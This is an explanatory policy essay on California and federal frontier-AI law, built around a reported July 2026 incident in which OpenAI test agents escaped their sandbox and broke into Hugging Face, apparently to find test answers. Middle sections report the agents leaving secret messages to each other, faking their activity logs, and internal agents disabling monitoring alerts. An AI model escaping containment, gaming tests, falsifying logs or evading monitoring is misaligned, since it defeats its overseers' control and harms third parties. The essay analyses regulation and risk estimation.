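In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Such a statute would look valuable compared with no law, but if the three state laws would otherwise continue, its duties would add almost nothing for developers that operate nationwide. It could even reduce safety if it stopped states from passing stricter rules or if federal enforcement of the same duties were weaker.

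The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the same month, would have added more. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it included transparency duties similar to California's, independent audits, and $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS notes that the draft also included a three-year override of state laws on AI development. It would therefore have added the audits and the money, but lost whatever the states would have done in those three years. By December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the leading proposals in Congress would have left stronger state laws in force, avoiding that loss.

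## Which laws applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, a month after the Great American AI Act draft appeared, an accident tested California's existing laws. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task with little human direction, in a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

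KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could measure their ability accurately. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's court filing, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. It found that the agents had opened five customer datasets. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

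OpenAI, a frontier developer, had lost control of its models, and they had attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 lists both loss of control and cyberattacks without human oversight as sources of catastrophic risk. But according to California officials, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

### Why no report was due

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The bill defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

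| Critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this kills or injures a person | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage) | No sign of harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures a person | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
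| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception clause can cover a near miss. The other three require an injury or enormous damage, so agents could break into a hospital's computers and leave them working without triggering any of those clauses.

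KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is open to question because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the evaluator METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still say that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 gives no test for deciding this. The developer also makes the first judgement, when it decides whether to file a report.

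At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month. In September the office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't show whether this incident was reportable.

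A later discovery seems to fit the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was using those agents for work. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI told the state about this. A report about Hugging Face would also have informed officials but not the public.

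### What the vetoed bill would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a safety incident more broadly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any safety incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of them fit the July attack: a model acting on its own in a way no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither requires an injury or deception, and the definition has no exception for tests.

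State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a website for AI developers didn't raise the risk of anything as serious as the bill's "critical harm".

It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have kept the agents contained. Its most demanding rule, a ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, exempted training and reasonable evaluation. Its cybersecurity duty was mainly to protect the model from outsiders. The bill would also have required developers to have a way to shut their models down quickly, but OpenAI couldn't have used one in time without knowing that something was wrong.

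The more promising parts were a general duty of reasonable care, a written safety protocol that the developer had to follow, and yearly outside audits from 1 January 2026. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI sealed its test environment. But the first audit could have come after July, or the auditor could have checked the paperwork and missed the software flaw.

SB 1047 also had larger penalties than SB 53. For a first violation that damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the SB 53 maximum.

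The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model, so this wasn't the problem Newsom raised in his veto message, that a law covering only the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. The California State Assembly's analysts had described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and the difference that mattered in July was the definition of an incident. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

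### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares.

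Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

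OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and that most known cases were of low severity. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC as saying that Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar attacks by their own models. These reports may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't rebut the charge that the company misled people about those precautions.

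The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also asks for restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

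The court orders available under the two older laws probably matter more than the money. Under those laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas the attorney general can win only a fine for a developer's breach of SB 53.

The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention SB 53. This is a little surprising, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework or misleading people about catastrophic risk, and Bonta alleges something close to both. One possible reason for the omission is that SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the framework. The Unfair Competition Law is broader, and it also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still enter the case.

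SB 53 did help the state by leaving other laws in force. Its duties add to those under existing law and don't limit existing remedies. If the legislature had made compliance with SB 53 a complete defence, OpenAI might now be using it to block a lawsuit over an attack that SB 53 did nothing to prevent.

Bonta was still promoting the case in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As far as press reports show, no court has ruled on his claims.

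### What each layer of law added

Other officials had acted before Bonta sued. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that in early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk tests. Three weeks later one of them, Alabama's attorney general, issued a subpoena and announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Four advocacy groups then sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

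| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Its own detection |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Its own announcement |
| Early August | 15 states demand records and a halt to risky tests | Consumer law |
| 10 August | A California official says the hack fell below the reporting threshold | SB 53 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | Consumer law |
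| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | Attorney general's investigative powers |
| 12 November | Advocacy groups sue five developers | Unfair Competition Law |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |

Nothing in the table happened before the attack, although the older laws already applied to OpenAI in June. So did a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta and other officials cleared the company's restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement belongs in the baseline because the state's leverage came from OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, not from an AI statute. But most of OpenAI's rivals never needed such clearance, so treating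 OpenAI as typical would overstate how much existing law restrains them.

The agreement didn't keep the agents contained, but it may have helped the state respond. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

SB 53 seems to have added very little. The law required OpenAI's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, but the agents escaped anyway. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law.

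A broader duty to report might not have done more in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did, but it could have revealed more of the other incidents. If OpenAI disclosed 27 of 80 incidents, then u0 for disclosure (uptake without a rule) was about a third. If OpenAI had obeyed a reporting duty 90% of the time, the state would have learned of 72 incidents, 45 more than the public had heard about.

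OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Suppose there was a 60% chance that it would have considered this activity reportable under a broader law, a 50% chance that the state would then have pushed it to tighten its test environment before July, and a 70% chance that the fix would have stopped the attack. Under these assumptions, the broader law would have had about a 21% chance of preventing the attack (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21).

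Unlike a reporting duty, a direct duty to contain and monitor experimental models doesn't depend on an official reacting in time. With 80% compliance and the same 70% chance that the fix holds, it would have had a 56% chance of preventing the attack. These inputs are guesses, and a security expert might reasonably halve or double some of them. But unless compliance with the containment duty is below 30%, it is still more likely than the reporting duty to have prevented the attack.

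### Did general law work?

People who think existing law suffices can make a good case from this episode. Bonta needed no AI statute to sue, and he sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a case about a new kind of accident. His office got OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control, whereas SB 53 had produced no report on the attack. The remedies he seeks are also stronger than SB 53's.

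The damage was also small compared with the harms SB 53 targets. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is worried about agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems. If a judge orders safer testing now, the order will come under general law, after the harm to Hugging Face but before any of those larger harms.

The opposing case is that all these laws were in force when OpenAI ran the tests, and the threat of lawsuits didn't lead it to secure the tests. The government didn't intervene until Hugging Face had found the intruders, stopped them and told the public. As a technology company, Hugging Face could do this itself. When OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, the public didn't learn of the company's role until Reuters reported it in September. General law works much less well when victims don't notice an attack or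 can't tell whose agents were responsible.

Voluntary scrutiny was limited too. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Subpoenas can compel a company to disclose more, but Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

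Computer-crime law looks like the most natural fit, but it may be awkward to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and might face indictments. But these laws generally punish people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A legal nonprofit has sued under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

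The critics of general law are right about the July attack, because no law stopped the test before the agents got out. Whether general law will protect the next victim depends on how the court rules on the nuisance claim. If the state wins, officials would have a way to act against unsafe testing before anyone is hurt, but they would have to wait for another break-in if the court rules that a risk of future attacks isn't a nuisance.

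One case can't show how often general law fails, partly because this one drew attention when prevention failed. If fear of lawsuits or the framework that SB 53 requires had stopped ten other escapes, none would have made the news. Hugging Face also knew it had been attacked and lost fairly little, so the case is a poor guide to hidden or enormous harms.

The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to any trend. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. By November, the advocacy groups were citing reports that developers were investigating thousands of possible incidents. The companies had begun searching their records, which probably explains much of the increase.

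### New rules after the attack

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. This is close to the containment duty in the example above, and it would apply at the stage when the agents escaped.

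OpenAI may also have a self-interested reason to ask for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, thinks smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. If OpenAI is already paying for the safeguards, the rule would change little there, and most of the extra safety would have to come from its rivals. The burden on competitors is therefore both a reason to suspect the proposal and its main benefit, provided the rule covers only developers whose models are dangerous enough to need it.

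OpenAI's voluntary steps have already changed the baseline for such a rule. The company says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. In August it paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. An amendment to SB 53 would make these measures harder to abandon once the publicity fades.

Newsom also issued an order in September, and plans followed on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. If OpenAI's agents escape less often next year, it will be hard to tell whether the lawsuit, the state's measures or the company's own precautions were responsible.

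## How can the effect on catastrophes that have not happened be estimated?

No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, and no frontier model has escaped its developer and killed people on a large scale. An estimate of how much protection a rule adds against such events therefore can't start from a count, and investigators can't trace them step by step as they did the July attack on Hugging Face.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose frontier models have for four years been capable enough to cause one. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 6% if the annual risk were 50%, 66% if it were 10%, and 99.6% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore does little to distinguish a 10% annual risk from a 0.1% one.

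A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of whether a rule works. If SB 53 had cut the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.08%, the chance of no catastrophe in 2026 would have risen from 99.90% to 99.92%. At those rates, researchers would wait an average of 1,000 years for a catastrophe without the law and 1,250 years with it, and the models would have changed completely by then.

### Break-even analysis

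Break-even analysis calculates how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a harm to be worth its cost, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how much the rule would actually reduce it. The analyst divides the rule's cost by the size of the harm. US agencies use this method when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. Under Circular A-4, the federal guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), they work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits. OMB issued a new version of the circular in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

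Homeland-security agencies rely on break-even analysis because they can't count attacks that didn't happen. In November 2024 TSA, the US transport security agency, proposed cybersecurity rules for railways, transit systems and pipelines that would cost about $308 million a year, including $98 million for freight rail. TSA found that the freight rail requirements would break even if they averted one $1 billion attack about every ten years, or one $20 billion attack every 204 years. An industry estimate put the cost of a complete freight rail shutdown at over $2 billion a day, so $20 billion is about ten days without freight trains.

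TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs, but its break-even tables don't include an estimate of how often attacks would happen without the rule. If a $1 billion attack on freight rail would happen once in 50 years, even a perfect rule couldn't prevent one every ten years. TSA had also imposed cybersecurity duties on some of these companies by emergency directive after a 2021 pipeline attack, so the new rule's benefit comes only from preventing attacks that the directives would not have prevented.

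The Coast Guard's 2025 cybersecurity rule for shipping costs about $139 million a year, and the agency described the benefits only in words, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, gave an earlier TSA rule on aircraft security four points out of five for its handling of uncertainty, which included break-even calculations for four attack scenarios. They gave it no points for evidence that previous aircraft rules had worked.

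A better version starts from an explicit estimate of the risk. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) studied a rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. An insurance-industry model, which weights thousands of possible attacks by probability, gave an expected loss from terrorism of $2.7–5.2 billion a year. To pay for itself, the rule had to cut that loss by 7–13%, or by 14–26% if the true risk was half as large and 3.5–6.6% if it was twice as large. Because the estimate adds up all the attacks, it also allows for terrorists switching to another target, which TSA's calculation ignores. But LaTourrette and Willis warn that the method shows only "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve".

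### What a frontier rule would have to do

Suppose an AI rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. To break even, the rule must cut the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points ($200 million divided by $1 trillion).

| Annual risk without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200%, which is impossible |
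| 0.1% | 20% (a fifth) |
| 1% | 2% (a fiftieth) |

Even if everyone agreed that the rule would remove 8% of the risk, it would be worth having only at a baseline above 0.25% a year. People with different estimates of the baseline could therefore still disagree about whether to pass the rule. The baseline must be the risk that remains under background law and voluntary practice.

The assumed size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If the event only just meets SB 53's $1 billion threshold, a rule costing $200 million a year would have to avert one every five years to break even. If the event is a $10,000 billion pandemic, the rule would only have to cut its annual probability by 0.002 percentage points. An analyst can therefore justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough disaster.

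Opponents can do the same with the cost. If the rule also delayed products worth $5 billion a year, the required cut would rise to 0.52 percentage points, over half of a 1% baseline and five times a 0.1% one. Because paperwork for a handful of developers costs little compared with almost any estimate of the harm, arguments about frontier rules that seem to be about catastrophe are often about whether the rule slows useful AI.

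### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

A fault tree can help to judge whether a rule would meet the target set by break-even analysis. The analyst starts from the catastrophe and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If any one event is enough, the analyst calculates the probability that at least one happens.

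In an invented example, a group tries to make a biological weapon with AI help in 20% of years. Half of these attempts get decisive help, 10% of the attempts that get help produce a weapon, and 10% of those weapons cause a catastrophe. The annual risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Without the rule, the group has a 37.5% chance of getting help from a model that the rule covers and a 20% chance of getting it from one that the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign open-weight model. If these chances are independent, the group has a 50% chance of getting help from at least one of them (1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). The rule halves the chance of help from a covered model, to 18.75%. The table shows the rule's effect and how it changes under three other assumptions about the world without the rule.

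| Assumption | Annual risk without the rule | With the rule | Cut in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.100% | 0.070% | 0.030 |
| Fear of lawsuits and voluntary effort already lower help from covered models to 25% | 0.080% | 0.070% | 0.010 |
| Uncovered models improve, and give help 60% of the time | 0.150% | 0.135% | 0.015 |
| The health department uses existing powers to make DNA companies screen orders, which halves the chance of making a weapon | 0.050% | 0.035% | 0.015 |

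A $200 million rule needs a cut of 0.02 points, so it passes only in the first row. DNA screening reduces the rule's effect even though it acts on a different step, because the rule can save only the people whom screening would have failed to protect. An analyst who looks only at the step the AI rule affects would miss this. In the third row, total risk rises and a rule on covered models becomes less valuable.

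Real risk models have many more branches. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks scenarios into parameters, matches each parameter to an indicator such as an AI model's test score, and asks experts how much a more capable AI model would raise that parameter. It relies on experts because the links between an AI model's abilities and real-world harm are too complex to calculate directly, and it compares this approach to practice in the nuclear industry. It also asks experts for a range and their confidence in it, which helps curb overconfidence.

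Fault trees have two weaknesses that better numbers won't fix. First, the steps are rarely independent, because a group skilled enough to get past a model's safeguards is probably better at laboratory work too. If the tree uses the average group's chance of success at each step, it will understate the risk. Second, a tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) stresses how hard it is to foresee every route to an extreme event, and adds that even the simplest formula for losses requires an estimate of the event's severity. For an engineered pandemic, that estimate might reasonably vary by a factor of a hundred.

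Near misses can help estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If each of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI admitted had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, their combined risk was about 0.08%. If the chance was one in 10,000, the combined risk was about 0.8%. This range is still wide, but investigators can examine what kept a particular loss of control from becoming a disaster, which is easier than estimating how likely AI is to cause a disaster in general.

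### Asking experts

The largest recent survey comes close to asking experts to estimate risk with and without a policy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. This procedure is called the Delphi method. They estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

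The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no further AI-specific measures. In this scenario, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

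Business as usual is close to the baseline needed to estimate the effect of AI law. But the difference between the scenarios combines what governments might require with what companies might do by choice, so it doesn't isolate that effect. Respondents who expected companies to adopt most of the measures anyway had no way to record that. No published survey seems to include expert estimates of the risk with and without a particular AI statute, holding existing law and voluntary practice fixed.

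The estimates also look suspiciously high. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be 85%. The experts didn't mean that, because the risks overlap heavily, but an expert who considers one danger at a time can easily overestimate each one. The definition of catastrophe also includes financial losses of $100 billion, a much lower bar than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

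The choice of forecasters can determine the conclusion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of the world's people by 2100. The median biosecurity expert put the chance at 10.25%, which is around the 90th percentile of estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. About a tenth of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. The experts may know more about the danger, or people who fear pandemics may be more likely to become experts. The superforecasters' records don't show which group is more accurate here, because those records come from questions that resolved within months or years.

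Spread over the rest of the century, 10.25% is about 0.14% a year, close to the lower working baseline in the break-even example. The 10.25% covers engineered pandemics from any cause, so an AI rule could affect only part of it. But a pandemic on that scale would kill more than 80 million people and do far more than $1,000 billion of damage, so a rule could break even with a smaller cut in the risk.

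Surveys like this are expensive, and few people know both AI and, say, virology. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore discussed whether language models could stand in for experts. In early attempts, the models were biased towards well-documented situations, different models gave inconsistent answers, and nobody could check the results against the truth. These problems matter most for unprecedented events, which are the ones the estimates are needed for.

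### How much is it worth spending?

Economists have instead asked how much society should pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

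*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a larger figure. It assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and compares a risky version of that future with a safe one that costs a fraction of consumption every year. Even with the risk parameters set at 0.01, the low end of AI experts' estimates, a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10% of consumption a year for safety.

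That price is for removing the whole risk, so it isn't the value of any actual rule. If the world consumes about $80 trillion a year, 10% of that is $8 trillion. If the value of a rule is proportional to the share of the risk it removes, a $200 million rule would be worthwhile if it removed one part in 40,000 of the risk. Almost any rule would pass this test, including a useless one, because nobody could tell a rule that removes one part in 40,000 from a rule that removes nothing.

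The same assumptions make delay extremely expensive. At 30% growth, a rule that postponed the boom by a year would leave people about a fifth poorer in each later year than without the rule (1.03 / 1.30 = 0.79, if growth without AI is 3%). The models therefore strongly support spending on safety research and give much weaker support to rules that slow development. They can't be used to estimate how much safety either would add, because that depends on whether it leads to measures that work and that developers wouldn't have taken anyway.

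### Paying for information

A rule that prevents nothing directly can still be worth its cost if legislators learn from it when a stricter rule is needed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier AI carries a 1% annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 90% chance that the annual risk is only 0.01%. Suppose also that a strict licensing law would halve the risk at a cost of $2 billion a year.

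Without more information, the average risk is 0.109%. Halving it would save about $545 million a year, so the licensing law isn't worth its $2 billion cost. If a reporting rule revealed that the risk was 1%, legislators could pass the licensing law and save $5 billion a year, a net gain of $3 billion. The chance of learning this is one in ten, so the reporting rule is worth up to $300 million a year.

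That figure is an upper limit. If reports revealed a high risk only 60% of the time, and legislators then acted only half the time, the value would fall to $90 million. If a third of those discoveries would have come out anyway, through lawsuits, leaks or voluntary publication, it would fall to $60 million. That is still probably more than it costs a handful of developers to file reports. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could lead legislators to require licenses for a harmless technology.

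The value of incident reporting depends heavily on what a developer has to report. SB 53 will give little warning, since most of its incident reports are due only after someone is hurt. A duty to report near misses would cost slightly more and reveal far more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that existing regulators may need no new authority over AI to deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover, and the same applies to reports of near misses.

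### Should legislators wait for proof?

A rule written early may turn out to be pointless or harmful, but one written after there is proof may come too late. People in AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. Disagreement over it is largely about how much legislators would learn by waiting.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against requiring proof before acting. It says that a high standard of evidence leads legislators to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends that the first AI rules help people find and study the risks. The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. The paper's stronger point is that developers hold most of the evidence, so a legislature that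 waits without requiring disclosure may know little more in five years than it does now.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence alongside observed harm. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours market solutions, recommends "strategic forbearance" instead. Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, watch what goes wrong, and write rules for AI once they had data. ICLE argues that waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, because a legislature can still write a better rule later. Customers abandon a bad product, but a bad rule stays in force until someone repeals it, and companies build their systems around it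 in the meantime.

ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. For nearly two decades, the Act barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing passenger safety rules for spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and they remained liable in tort. The industry grew, and the FAA can now base its standards on flight data.

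The spaceflight precedent supports holding off on regulation less than ICLE suggests. Passengers had accepted the risk in writing, and the FAA still licensed launches and enforced standards to protect everyone else. Frontier AI laws are mainly meant to protect people who haven't accepted the risk. The 2004 act was also specific to its technology and required disclosure, so it resembles SB 53 more than it resembles relying on general law. Yet ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design, develop and train models, which could remove some of the disclosure duties that would supply the data.

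Waiting to regulate preserves later choices only if mistakes made in the meantime are reversible. A sunset clause can make a rule reversible, and ICLE itself recommends sunset clauses and regular reviews for AI rules, but a pandemic cannot be undone. This difference favours cheap, temporary rules that produce information. It gives much less support to an expensive licensing system, which would be hard to dismantle once companies and regulators depended on it.

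A forbearance deal for AI would also need its own definition of the "serious incident" that ends it. If only deaths counted, regulators might not act until the catastrophe they were waiting to learn about had happened. If a loss of control counted, the one involving OpenAI's agents in July would have ended the deal.
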